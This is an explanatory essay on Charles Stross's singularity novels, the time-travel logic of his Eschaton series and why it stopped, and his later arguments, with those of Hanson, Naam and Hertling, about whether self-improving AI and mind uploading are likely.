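# Charles Stross and the singularity: from writing singularity fiction to abandoning it

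## The singularity and the novels Stross built on it

Charles Stross is a British science fiction writer who made his name in the early 2000s with novels about a technological singularity, a point at which machines more intelligent than people change the world so fast that nobody before it can foresee what follows. *Singularity Sky* came out in 2003, its sequel *Iron Sunrise* in 2004 and *Accelerando* in 2005. Stross then left the *Singularity Sky* series at two books, argued against a coming singularity in a 2011 essay, and by 2025 was building a fictional setting that rules one out. Whether he lost a belief in the singularity depends on how much he believed in it when he wrote the books, and he answered questions about that at some length at the time.

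Stross came to the subject from the computer industry. According to *Charles Stross* (2005), in the science fiction magazine *Locus*, he qualified as a pharmacist, retrained in computer science, and worked as a technical author and programmer until 2000, when he began to write full time. His last programming job was at an internet start-up during the dot-com boom, and *Accelerando* grew out of it.

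### What Vinge meant by the word

The idea Stross used came from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defined the event by its cause, the use of technology to create minds with greater-than-human intelligence. He saw several ways this could happen. Computers might become intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might merge so closely with their machines that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

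Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans invent thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads first. A superhuman mind that ran those trials far faster would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the animals, and it could invent a still better mind, which could do the same in even less time. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in the 1960s and named it an intelligence explosion. John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" before that, though Vinge thought he had in mind only ordinary technical progress, not the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered essential.

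He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he allowed that it might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, he wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further progress needed, and no machine would ever wake up.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs very fast, while a "strongly" superhuman mind differs in kind from a human one. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the singularity, which would make that world hard to describe.

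### Why it troubles a novelist

Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep their stories consistent with known science, felt the problem early. Vinge reported that they had begun to see "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set unimaginable developments millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to such developments within decades. Even a modest interplanetary empire seemed to belong to beings no human author could portray.

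A second difficulty is that a plot needs characters whose choices make a difference. In *From Dungeons to Singularity*, an interview from shortly before *Accelerando* appeared, Stross said that human thoughts in a post-singularity universe matter about as much to events as the barking of dogs matters to air traffic control. Even an author who knew what came after the singularity would have trouble finding a protagonist there.

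In a later version of *Technological Singularity*, Vinge observed that one could sort modern space adventures by the trick each author used to deny superhuman machines or keep them at a safe distance. He told *Strange Horizons* that his own trick was the "Zones" of his space operas, which limit how far technology can progress in different regions of the galaxy. Many of his colleagues avoided the near future. *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?*, a 2004 feature in *Popular Science*, described a field that had retreated into fantasy, alternate history and interstellar civilisations ten thousand years away, with only a few writers still trying to imagine the next decades. Stross, one of the few, told the magazine that they were "staring into a fogbank".

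Stross thought the singularity was only one reason the future was hard to predict. In 2003 he pointed out that someone who thinks artificial intelligence is impossible will still struggle to extrapolate twenty years ahead. His example was the mobile phone. A computer scientist from 1960 would quickly understand its design but would have a hard time grasping how phones had changed social life. Science fiction had missed the personal computer almost completely, and he assumed his own work was missing something just as large.

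Readers of Stross on this subject need to distinguish a premise from a forecast. A premise is something a story assumes in order to work, and the author need not expect it to happen. Nobody thinks H. G. Wells expected a time machine. A forecast is a claim about the real world that events can prove wrong, like Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. Singularity fiction blurs the two more than most fiction does, because Vinge produced both and some of the stories begin only a few years from the reader's present. A novelist can also drop a premise because it has stopped yielding stories, without changing any forecast, and can come to dislike a movement without deciding that its predictions are false.

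### A superintelligence that keeps its distance

In *Singularity Sky* and *Iron Sunrise* the singularity lies in the past. Some time in the twenty-first century a superintelligence called the Eschaton emerged, and in a single day it removed nine-tenths of the people on Earth and scattered them across planets thousands of light years apart. It forbade them to violate causality, by sending anything back in time, in any way that could affect its own history, and it destroys civilisations that try. Otherwise it mostly leaves people alone, and roughly a century and a half later they have their own starships, police states and revolutions.

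Stross explained the Eschaton's purpose in Jon Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), a public discussion that the novelist Cory Doctorow led on the WELL, an early online community, from late October to December of that year. The Eschaton was partly a "tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity", a problem for anyone who writes space opera, large-scale adventure fiction set across many worlds. It also let him include faster-than-light travel without the time paradoxes that relativity implies. With a very powerful but very incurious mind in the background, the human characters can still have human adventures.

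Stross had wanted to write about politics. The book is about what happens to a rigidly hierarchical society, the New Republic, when the Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, arrives at one of its colonies and hands out advanced technology to anyone with a new story to tell. (Mind uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into another medium, usually a computer.) He modelled the Republic's military expedition on the Russian Baltic Fleet's disastrous voyage to Tsushima in 1904 and 1905. In his account of how the book came together, he lists the Eschaton among "a few other random factors".

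Even the title of *Singularity Sky* is weak evidence of Stross's interests. He had called the book *Festival of Fools*, and renamed it when his publisher's marketing staff objected that another novel on its list had a similar name. He said in *From Dungeons to Singularity* that the new title signified nothing about the content. That is a slight overstatement, because the colony in the book goes through something very like a small singularity when the Festival arrives, and a reviewer for *Strange Horizons* had good reason to describe the setting as post-singularity fiction. But the machine intelligence is there to make possible a plot about people.

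### The event from inside, and some centuries after

*Accelerando* takes the opposite approach and depicts the singularity directly. It began as a single story, "Lobsters", which *Asimov's Science Fiction* published in June 2001. Stross told *Locus* that halfway through a sequel he had the "insane idea" of a trilogy of trilogies covering three generations of one family. The magazine ran all nine stories between 2001 and 2004, and the novel, which he said differed from them by about 10%, followed in July 2005. The work took five years. He had so much trouble with one of the stories, "Nightfall", that he broke off to write a 600-page fantasy novel for light relief.

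The first three stories are about Manfred Macx, an entrepreneur who gives his ideas away and who helps a group of uploaded lobsters escape human control. His daughter Amber then travels to a nearby star as an uploaded mind, in a ship the size of a drinks can. By the time she returns, posthuman intelligences are dismantling the inner planets to turn them into computers and are running an economy in which no human can compete. Amber's son Sirhan lives among the refugees, in a habitat floating in the atmosphere of Saturn. Most of humanity fares badly over the century. Stross stays with a family that keeps falling further behind the new minds, and never really shows those minds from within. He tracks the change outside the family with a number, the computing power of the solar system per kilogram of its matter, a measure he credited to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

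Stross started from a feeling more than a theory. Programmers at his start-up used to joke that five "web years" went by in each calendar year, and he began to wonder what life would feel like if change really did become exponential. Twenty years later he told AFP that he had been trying to "bottle up all the future shock" of that job, which had brought him close to a nervous breakdown.

Stross said in 2005 that *Accelerando* follows its characters through a "hard take-off". The term usually means that AI goes from human level to far above it in days or months, while a slow or soft take-off lasts years or decades. By that standard he mislabelled his own novel, which spreads the change over most of a century. Its opening part is titled "Slow Takeoff". Vinge, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, listed the book among the soft take-offs, where the transition lasts for years and people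 may not agree on when it began or ended. The novel's uploaded crew have this disagreement in a simulated Amsterdam pub. One says the singularity happened four years ago, another says 2016, and a third says that the whole notion is silly and there has been no such thing.

*Glasshouse* (2006) is set in the same universe, about five centuries later. Stross called it a psychological thriller. Setting it so long after the singularity let him write about people who live with the resulting technology without depicting the singularity itself. According to *Locus*, the book was a Hugo finalist and won the Prometheus Award.

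Some reviewers have placed *Accelerando* and *Glasshouse* in the same future history as the Eschaton novels. Stross ruled that out on the WELL in November 2003, well before *Accelerando* came out as a book. He said that it has no connection with *Singularity Sky* or *Iron Sunrise* and shares its universe only with *Glasshouse*. He repeated the link between *Accelerando* and *Glasshouse* in the closing posts of *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Stross, 2003). His reasons for giving up the Eschaton series therefore need not apply to those two books. In 2005 he said *Accelerando* was "almost certainly" the only book he would write about a singularity in Vinge's sense, so he did not count the Eschaton novels as examples.

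### What he believed while he was writing them

The WELL discussion is the best record of Stross's views in these years, because other people pressed him on them directly. One participant enjoyed the parody in *Singularity Sky* of the extropians, a 1990s movement that hoped technology would bring longer life, greater intelligence and mind uploading. Stross, who read the extropians' mailing list, described himself as a "fellow-traveller". He didn't object to their goals and principles, but he didn't accept all of their ideas, and he thought some of their proposed methods were pretty dubious.

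Another participant asked to what extent he set his stories in a future he found believable. Stross replied that he could not predict the future but could try to invent a plausible one. He judged *Singularity Sky* "not very" believable and among the less probable outcomes, because it relied on a powerful force at large in the universe to hold things together and included faster-than-light travel. He thought *Accelerando* was "a bit more rigorous" because it started much closer to the present, but he expected it to be obsolete by the time he finished it.

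Both objections are to the devices that made the space opera possible, the guardian and the fast ships. Neither concerns the claim that people might build a machine cleverer than themselves, so this was not an early rejection of the singularity. "Obsolete" does not mean refuted either, since Stross had just explained at length that near-future fiction dates quickly, whatever it assumes.

Elsewhere in the same conversation, Stross expressed doubts about the singularity as a real prospect. Doctorow asked whether he accepted the idea, central to *Singularity Sky*, that the right tools in the right hands would cure the world's inequalities, and Stross said not completely. People want incompatible things, he said, and a machine that makes anything is little help to someone who wants a hundred square kilometres of wilderness on a planet of 50 billion. He thought Vinge's other route, raising human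 intelligence by joining people to computers, could change the situation completely, but somebody would first have to work out what intelligence is. Google made him a better researcher but would not help him use a lathe. He also said that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was close to its limit, and that computing might stall as aerospace had after 1968. Vinge had listed something similar as the symptom of a world where no singularity comes, though Stross did not draw that conclusion.

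By 2005 Stross could sound much more confident. In *Hadron Age SF (42)*, a post on the website HiLoBrow, Glenn (2022) quotes an interview from the time of *Accelerando*'s publication but doesn't say where it appeared. In it Stross took mature nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) "as a given by the late 21st century". He saw "no real practical stumbling blocks" to connecting human brains, and the software running on them, directly to computers. He said these developments together would dwarf everything that had happened to the species since agriculture.

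Those bold forecasts sit awkwardly beside Stross's caution in 2003, but they do not quite contradict it. Vinge had made superhuman intelligence the test, and connecting a brain to a computer does not by itself make anyone more intelligent. In the words Glenn quotes, Stross predicted two of the technologies that appear throughout *Accelerando*, over most of a century, but he did not predict the runaway.

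He was also losing patience with some of the people drawn to the singularity. *Popular Science* reported that he and Doctorow tended to scoff at programmers who longed to leave their bodies and live for ever inside a computer. In *From Dungeons to Singularity* he said that reality had fallen shockingly short of the future he had imagined for "Lobsters". He also talked about a wiki he had put online to mock writers who used the singularity as "Magic Pixie Dust".

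In September 2012, Stross said in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012) that he had written about these ideas "rather less critically" in *Accelerando* than in *The Rapture of the Nerds*, the comic novel he and Doctorow had just published. That seems right as a description of the fiction, because in the stories uploading works and the machines do take over. But in conversation he had been hedging since at least 2003.

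## Faster-than-light travel, causality and the unwritten third Eschaton novel

In the Eschaton novels, ships and messages can travel faster than light, which under special relativity means they can also reach the past. Stross needed a way to handle this before he could construct a plot. The device he chose worked for the first book but caused difficulties in the second, and it is probably a large part of why there is no third.

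### How a fast message becomes an early one

Einstein's theory assumes that everyone moving at a steady speed measures the same speed for light. As a result, two people moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time.

Suppose a long ship is moving away from Earth at 0.6 of the speed of light, and a lamp exactly in its middle flashes. For the crew, the light travels equal distances at equal speeds, so it reaches the bow and the stern at the same moment. Seen from Earth, the stern moves toward the light while the bow moves away from it, so the light reaches the stern first.

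Suppose each end is one light-second (the distance light travels in a second) from the lamp, as measured from Earth. The gap between the light and the stern closes at 1.6 light-seconds per second, so the light arrives after 0.625 seconds. The gap to the bow closes at only 0.4 light-seconds per second, so the light takes 2.5 seconds. Measured from Earth, the two arrivals are therefore 1.875 seconds and 3.125 light-seconds apart. Dividing the time by the distance gives 0.6 seconds per light-second, the same figure as the ship's speed.

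On a diagram with distance running across the page and time running up it, Earth's "now" is a horizontal line. The crew's "now" is a tilted line that rises by 0.6 years for each light-year ahead of the ship and falls by 0.6 years for each light-year behind it. If *t* is time in years and *x* is distance from Earth in light-years, events that are simultaneous for the crew all have the same value of *t* − 0.6*x*.

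Suppose Earth sends the ship a signal at *t* = 0, when the ship is 10 light-years away. The signal is instantaneous in Earth's frame (its own system of measuring distances and times), so it arrives at *t* = 0 and *x* = 10. The crew reply at once with a signal that is instantaneous in their frame, so it travels along their tilted line, where *t* − 0.6*x* is constant. At the ship, that constant is 0 − 6 = −6. The reply therefore reaches Earth, where *x* = 0, at *t* = −6, six years before Earth sent the first signal.

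If the crew reply "do not send" and Earth obeys, then nobody sent the message the crew were answering. Earth and the crew transmit by the same rule, so each could do what the other did.

Even if the signals travel at twice the speed of light instead of instantaneously, a reply can still arrive before the original message was sent, provided the ship recedes at more than 0.8 of light speed. The problem grows with distance. With instantaneous signals, a ship 100 light-years away, receding at the original 0.6 of light speed, could reply 60 years early. Ordinary radio doesn't cause this problem, because a reply from 10 light-years away takes ten years to arrive and no tilt of the line is steep enough to cancel that delay.

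### A novelist's ways out

One remedy is to decree that every faster-than-light signal is instantaneous in a single preferred frame, whoever sends it. If that frame is Earth's, the crew's reply arrives at *t* = 0, not earlier. This removes the paradox but gives up a central principle of relativity, that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion. Plenty of space opera makes this assumption without mentioning it.

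An author can also keep relativity and add a law of nature that forbids paradoxes. The physicist Stephen Hawking conjectured that real physics has a law like this. In fiction, time machines then tend to break down whenever somebody tries to use them, or every attempt to change the past turns out to have always been part of it. Either can make a good short story, but over a series they leave the characters with little to decide.

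Stross later made the austere choice to give up faster-than-light travel altogether. In his 2013 novel *Neptune's Brood*, according to Kirkus Reviews, ships take hundreds of years to travel between stars and nothing moves faster than a laser beam.

In *Singularity Sky*, Stross put somebody in charge of time travel. This is useful for a plot because, unlike a law of nature, an enforced law is one that people can try to break, hope to get away with breaking, and argue about whether anyone is watching.

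### The Eschaton's rule

Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) reproduces the three commandments in which the Eschaton announced itself to the people it had scattered. In the first, it gives its name and says it is not their god. In the second, it says it is descended from them and exists in their future. The third is "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

A light cone, in this sense, contains every event early enough and near enough to have influenced a later one without anything travelling faster than light. The Eschaton's "historic" cone therefore contains whatever might have contributed to its own origin. Someone who could send a message far enough back could warn the people who were about to create it, or kill them. The commandment is self-defence, and it does not ban faster-than-light travel altogether. Human crews may go where they like as long as they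 avoid what Strange Horizons calls closed timelike paths, routes through space and time that lead back into the traveller's own past. The Eschaton does not hold itself to the same standard, since the wormholes it used to disperse humanity moved the settlers in time as well as space.

*Singularity Sky* builds a good plot on this rule. The New Republic's navy plans a course that loops through time, so that its fleet will reach the colony early enough to catch the Festival unprepared. The admirals think they can stay close enough to the rule to escape punishment. Aboard their flagship are Rachel Mansour, a United Nations agent sent to prevent such a violation, and Martin Springfield, an engineer secretly working for the Eschaton, who has tampered with the drive. The Eschaton itself stays offstage and leaves the intervention to these two people.

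In the online discussion that Lebkowsky hosted in 2003, Stross said he used the Eschaton to get past the singularity and to allow faster-than-light travel without breaking causality, which he said general relativity forbids. The remark explains the device's purpose clearly, but its physics is slightly off. Special relativity is enough to create the conflict between faster-than-light travel and causality, as the receding ship shows. The equations of general relativity do not by themselves require causality to hold, and in 1949 Kurt Gödel found a solution to them that contains closed loops in time.

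The two functions conflict. The superintelligence has to be remote and uninterested for a novelist to write past the singularity, because otherwise human decisions stop mattering. But to protect causality, it has to watch everywhere, forever, and be able to act before an offence takes place. Stross could balance these demands in a book where the offender was a backward navy that never had a chance, but a sequel needed a more dangerous enemy.

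### A guardian that is hard to threaten

The Eschaton exists in the future and can act on the past, so it ought to know about any enemy who could destroy it and have removed them before they became a danger. Any villain who remains in the story is therefore either harmless or there with the Eschaton's permission. Readers can work this out, which makes it hard for them to worry about any of the characters.

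*Iron Sunrise* opens with the destruction of a star and the inhabited planet orbiting it, apparently by a weapon that violates causality, the one crime the Eschaton is supposed to make impossible. The dead planet's automatic defences have already launched a retaliatory strike at the planet suspected of the attack, and someone is murdering the surviving diplomats who could call it off. Rachel and Martin return to investigate. Much of the story follows Wednesday, a teenage refugee whom the Eschaton has been quietly educating.

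The ReMastered, a totalitarian movement, are behind the killings. In 2003, before the book was published, Stross described them as "Neitzschean space nazi types". They serve an unborn god, a rival superintelligence that they plan to create once the Eschaton is gone. In the review *Iron Sunrise, By Charlie Stross*, elfs compared them to Nazis who have made a deal with one of H. P. Lovecraft's dark gods.

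To make the ReMastered frightening, Stross had to weaken the Eschaton's greatest advantage. According to the wiki TV Tropes, the Eschaton does not experience time in a straight line, yet it has no "future" memories of the ReMastered. The book hints that this is because they may have won. TV Tropes also describes it as odd that the Eschaton can erase threats from existence but has not erased this one.

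A gap in the memory of a being that should remember the future is a clever idea, and much more sinister than another fleet of warships, but the book doesn't resolve it. Three readers took it as the start of something larger. DD-B's *Book Note*, a reader's notes from January 2005, describes a possible real threat to the Eschaton that "to my mind is never resolved". In May 2007 elfs was disappointed by an ending that set up a continuing war. Christian Sauvé, in his review *Iron Sunrise, Charles Stross*, liked the same ending very much and called it a slingshot, because it sends the story off at speed just when everything seems to be winding down.

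Another of DD-B's complaints concerns the singularity more than time travel. The people of *Iron Sunrise* have mind backups, cloned bodies and implanted memories, yet their society seems hardly changed. Sauvé noticed that they also had blogs, and worried that the book would date. Keeping the superintelligence in the background allowed Stross to write about recognisable people, but it also left him with a far future that looks a good deal like 2004.

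### How the series stopped

Stross began to back away from the series almost as soon as the second book was out. Sauvé, writing before the Hugo Awards of August 2005, reported that Stross had said on Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups, that he had "grown doubtful about the Eschaton universe" and had no immediate plans to return to it. In November 2003 he had been looking forward to the sequel, so the doubts seem to have set in while he was finishing *Iron Sunrise* or soon afterwards.

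Rich Horton's *Birthday Review* (2019) gives a more definite version. It reposts an assessment of the novel for Stross's birthday, and the text may well be much older than its date. Horton reported that Stross "now declares himself finished" with the setting, which by then comprised the two novels and one novelette, "Bear Trap". Horton guessed that the setting had come to seem shopworn to Stross, though he himself thought it could profitably supply more stories. That explanation is a reviewer's impression of Stross's mood, not a reason Stross gave.

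Some traces of a third book survive in publishing data. FictionDB's *Eschaton 3* lists a 400-page hardcover under that name from Orbit, Stross's British publisher, dated June 2007. The plot summary, however, describes a robot courier in a solar system where humans are extinct, which is the story of *Saturn's Children*. Author Wars' *Saturn's Children* gives the 2008 Orbit edition of that novel the same ISBN. The simplest explanation is that Orbit reserved a place for a third Eschaton novel and Stross filled it with *Saturn's Children*.

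That does not prove there was a contract. Publishers and booksellers create placeholder entries from little information, and "Eschaton 3" could have been a label for whatever science fiction novel Stross delivered next. He was certainly selling books well before he wrote them. In January 2005 he told Locus that he had nine novels under contract and had already handed in seven.

In September 2010 Stross announced on his blog that a third Eschaton book was unlikely. The post was the fourth in a series called "Books I Will Not Write" and was titled "Space Pirates of KPMG", after the accountancy firm. The unwritten novel therefore had at least a title and a comic premise, but it is less clear how far he had plotted it.

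Another entry in the series describes a well-developed idea that was never commissioned, an alternate history in which the novelist William S. Burroughs works for the CIA and hunts a gangster named Adolf Hitler. In MetaFilter's *The Library of Dream* (2010), a discussion of that post, readers begged for the book, and one was willing to degrade himself for more Eschaton stories. Stross turned down the alternate history, saying that the research would be monstrous and that he was busy with another novel. Nothing connects those reasons with the Eschaton series.

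Stross may have reused the joke from the unwritten novel's 2010 title in *Neptune's Brood*, which has space pirates who are also insurance underwriters, as Bureau42 mentions in its review. The only evidence for this is the close resemblance between the two.

Stross's fullest explanation is a blog post called "Crib Sheet: Iron Sunrise", which was online by June 2013. The account of it here is secondhand, from a reader who recommended the post that month to anyone who had finished the novel. According to this reader, the post explains that the series stopped where it did because Stross had painted himself into a corner.

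The reader didn't say which corner. The novels suggest one, though this is an inference from the plot, not Stross's own account. A third book would have had to settle the war that *Iron Sunrise* begins. If the Eschaton wins, its power over the past makes the victory look inevitable, and the gap in its memory needs explaining away. If it loses early enough, it never scatters humanity across the galaxy, and the setting can't exist. A later defeat would preserve that history, at least for a while, but it would give control of time to the god of the ReMastered, who have no interest in leaving ordinary people alone to have adventures.

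elfs offered a theory of how Stross gets into such difficulties: he writes each story only once and finds out what he is doing along the way. For the first novel at least, that is wrong. Stross told Lebkowsky's forum that an early draft of *Singularity Sky* had no Festival in it and did not work until he added one. Revision can repair a single book in that way. It can't do much for a series whose first volume is already in the shops with the rules of time travel printed in it.

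### What a broken setting proves

None of this counts against a singularity in the real world. The Eschaton novels run into trouble because they combine faster-than-light ships with a power that can edit the past. If human time police replaced the superintelligence, readers could still ask why the police did not prevent the events of the story and how anyone could beat them. Without faster-than-light travel, a machine could still become more intelligent than its makers. In 2003 Stross had already called the setting implausible because of its guardian and its ships, but he did not dispute the possibility of such a machine.

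A weaker connection is that superintelligences make plotting difficult. Stross created the Eschaton partly because he could not see how to write human adventures in a world that a superintelligence was actively running, and *Iron Sunrise* shows how hard it is to keep one idle once the plot needs it. These difficulties would give a novelist reason to avoid superintelligences even if one were certain to arrive next year.

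The dates are also evidence against reading the decision as a loss of belief. Stross was expressing doubts about the Eschaton universe by the middle of 2005. That was the year *Accelerando* came out and he sounded most confident about the technology, making bold forecasts about nanotechnology and connecting brains to computers. His essay against a coming singularity came six years later.

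## The arguments Stross gives against a singularity

Stross published "Three arguments against the singularity" on his blog in June 2011. Readers of *Accelerando* kept emailing him because they assumed he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". His short answer was that Santa Claus doesn't exist, and his long answer discussed artificial intelligence, mind uploading and the idea that people already live in a computer simulation.

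CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces the essay with its comment thread. Stross first concedes that he can't prove that a hard take-off won't happen, that uploading won't work or that the world isn't a simulation. To prove any of this, he would have to show that some very complex activity is impossible when nobody has really attempted it, so he guesses how likely they are instead.

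Stross predicted no hard take-off, no slow one, and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" of any kind, as Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* reported on 22 June 2011. He expected machines to respond ever more attentively to human needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". His conclusion was more modest than this forecast. Stross, then 46, did not rule out the three ideas, but he thought it unwise to live as though they would arrive in his lifetime.

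In the comments, Stross wrote, "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen", according to a reader who copied the remark into the discussion under *Stross on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias. Stross said he was just tired of fans demanding to know exactly when they could upload themselves.

### Machines built to serve

Vinge's runaway growth in intelligence requires a machine of roughly human intelligence, which Stross thinks nobody is likely to build. He argues that human intelligence grew out of human bodies and survived because it helped primates survive. Much of what comes with it is useless to someone who wants a machine to do work. He expects developers to want software that understands speech and takes hints, but to leave out sleep, laziness, emotional instability and "motivations of its own". Stross doesn't want a self-driving car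 that argues about the destination or a robot housekeeper that spends the day watching television.

He also sees an ethical obstacle. If a conscious program has rights, switching it off might be murder, so societies might restrict research on such programs as they restrict destructive research on human embryos.

The novelist Karl Schroeder had suggested a way around this, which Stross used in his novel *Rule 34*. An AI could be conscious but have its sense of self attached to its owner, so that it experiences the owner's needs as its own. Stross thinks there is almost no chance that such a machine would try to raise its own intelligence for new purposes.

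A traditional reply to this is that the useful abilities might require consciousness, so a machine that understood language would also have to have a mind. A commenter under the essay raised this possibility but doubted it, because computers could already do half the things usually given as examples without any sign of consciousness. That doubt has become more plausible since then, which supports Stross's argument.

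His argument is weaker when he moves from "nobody wants a machine with a will" to "human-equivalent AI is unlikely". "Human-equivalent" can describe a machine that resembles a person or one that does a person's work equally well, and his reasons count only against building the first. A program could write software as well as a good engineer and have no moods. Another commenter told him that he had considered self-improving AI only on a human template. In a reply that appears to be his, Stross agreed that self-improvement would be very hard, but then returned to the human brain, which he said evolution may have tuned too finely for anyone to tweak.

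Hanson called the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He wrote that most thoughtful believers in a singularity would agree that designers will make AI helpful and leave out human failings. But this has little bearing on when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, whether the improvement will stay in one place or how it will affect economic growth. Hanson had just posted his own doubts about runaway improvement, and Stross linked to them.

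The most damaging objection is that AI can improve itself without wanting to, as long as its developers want better AI and use the AI they have to build it. If an engineer tells a program to find a faster training method, the program is the kind of obedient servant Stross describes, but its work still goes into its successor. This loop can run even if Stross is right about what customers want from a housekeeper. His argument excludes only a machine that improves itself for its own ends, which Vinge's definition never required.

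An argument from incentives describes only what most people will do. A commenter signing as Simon said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could.

### Uploads and simulated ancestors

Stross accepts that uploading is "not obviously impossible" unless one believes that mind and body are separate substances. He expects it to cause a religious conflict worse than the one over abortion. He reasons that if a copy of someone's brain running on a computer is that person, then the mind was always a physical pattern, and people who believe their dead relatives are in heaven will fight that conclusion.

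Stross also doubts that uploaded minds would flourish. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1993 compared a human mind in a world of software to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins. Stross adds that people evolved to live in bodies and among other living things, so uploads would keep returning to the real world or to faithful imitations of it.

Several Christians in the thread thought Stross had underestimated theology. One saw no reason why the soul wouldn't go wherever consciousness went. Another pointed out that Christian thinkers had for centuries discussed intelligent beings without souls. In any case, a dispute over whether people should upload themselves does not make uploading harder to achieve, and countries where few people objected could go ahead. Hanson made a similar point about Moravec's dolphins, arguing that unmodified uploads might still come first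 and dominate for a long time, even if they eventually lose to better software.

Stross left the stronger, technical case against early uploading to Ramez Naam, another novelist who writes about uploaded minds. Naam wrote guest posts for Stross's blog doubting that a singularity was near. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of one of those posts, he explains that the best non-invasive scanners cannot distinguish anything smaller than about 10,000 neurons. Methods that can trace individual connections require slicing the brain, which is fatal. An IBM simulation on the scale of a cat's brain ran about 600 times slower than real time and left out whole classes of cells that contribute to thinking. Naam still believes that uploading is possible, but he would not want to be the first to try it.

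The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the simulation argument. If advanced civilisations survive and run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, simulated people will far outnumber the originals, and anyone who can't tell which kind they are should think they are probably simulated. Stross suspects that such a civilisation would not be interested in ancestors as primitive as us, and he notes that people inside a simulation could never disprove the idea. Hanson replied that a tiny fraction of an enormous population can still be a large number. If there are a trillion descendants and one in a million runs a simulation, there will be a million simulated histories and only one real one. Neither man's point affects whether a machine will outthink its makers, so this part of the essay does not strengthen the case against the singularity.

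### How far improvement can feed on itself

Stross predicted that there would be no take-off, but his essay gives no account of how fast AI would improve if each AI designed its successor, which Naam supplied. If the effort needed to design a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a team with an ability of 1 builds an AI with an ability of 2, that AI is twice as able as the team but can design a successor only √2 times as intelligent as itself. The successor's ability is about 2.8, a gain of 41%. The next AI improves on that by a factor of √1.41, or about 19%. The gains keep shrinking, and ability levels off at 4, only double that of the first AI.

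The result depends heavily on the exponent. If effort rises as intelligence to the power *p*, the total gain after the first AI is 2 raised to the power 1/(*p* − 1). The gain is twofold for *p* = 2, fourfold for *p* = 1.5 and about a thousandfold for *p* = 1.1, and at *p* = 1 there is no ceiling. Naam took *p* = 2 from computational chemistry, where the fastest approximate methods scale that way, but designing minds may not resemble it. In his model, each generation also has the same time and computers, so the ceiling rises if developers add computers every round.

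Stross's real-world example is Intel, which uses enormous numbers of its own processors to design better ones. The doubling time of chip performance stayed roughly constant, so this feedback loop never led to runaway improvement. The example also shows that technology can help improve itself without any machine having desires.

Naam repeated Stross's premise about incentives almost exactly, including the example of a self-driving car with opinions. The science fiction writer William Hertling replied in 2014 that there were plenty of incentives. He pointed to the billions that companies and governments were spending, and said that when he asked a conference audience who would like Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a friend, more than half raised their hands. His better point was that users want machines to show initiative. They expect a self-driving car to find a faster route and avoid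 an accident, and they expect a customer-service agent to please the customer while controlling costs. Hertling said this requires "something like opinions and sentience", which concedes too much, since a route planner pursues a goal without having feelings. Even without feelings, a machine with goals and some freedom in pursuing them can surprise its owner.

Hertling agreed that there would be no hard take-off. If the first AI needs 10,000 computers and tries 1,000 improvements, each taking 12 hours to train and test, one round takes 1.4 years. He expected a soft take-off instead. Moore's law would let the same AI run on 100 computers ten years later and on a single computer ten years after that, until there was a population of AIs.

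In the comments under his 2011 essay, Stross argued that chipmakers had almost reached the end of Moore's law, and in October 2025 he wrote on his blog, *Charlie's Diary*, that it had been on its deathbed for over a decade. If chips stop improving, it will take longer than Hertling's twenty years, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

### Language models and the "spamularity"

In a short social media post, *THOUGHT FOR THE DAY*, Stross announced that "the singularity has been cancelled". He said it had been replaced by the "spamularity", an endless supply of spam generators that convince gullible humans that the generators are intelligent.

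The surviving copy of the post has no date, but a web forum had stored it by 7 February 2026. One reply links to a page about TESCREAL, an acronym that critics introduced in 2023 for movements including transhumanism and longtermism, so Stross probably wrote the post between 2023 and early 2026. The word "spamularity" is older than the chatbots, since Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity* used it in discussing a Stross post of 22 December 2010.

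He made a longer case in "Barnum's Law of CEOs", posted on 9 December 2025. Companies were ordering their staff to use LLMs even though, he wrote, the tools make programmers less productive. He cited a survey of about 7,000 professionals in which 87% of executives used AI at work, compared with 27% of employees. His explanation was that chief executives spend much of their time weighing competing arguments. Because LLMs are good at generating plausible arguments, he argued, executives mistake the tools for intelligence and assume they are equally useful to everyone else.

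Stross called this speculation, and it is an ingenious guess. The survey shows who uses the tools but not why. Executives may do more of the drafting and summarising that LLMs handle well.

Stross's evidence on productivity, which he quoted accurately, comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from large software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use AI.

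METR's study is good evidence about the programmers it tested, working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. Stross generalized this to "we know that LLMs reduce programmer productivity", a conclusion METR had warned against drawing.

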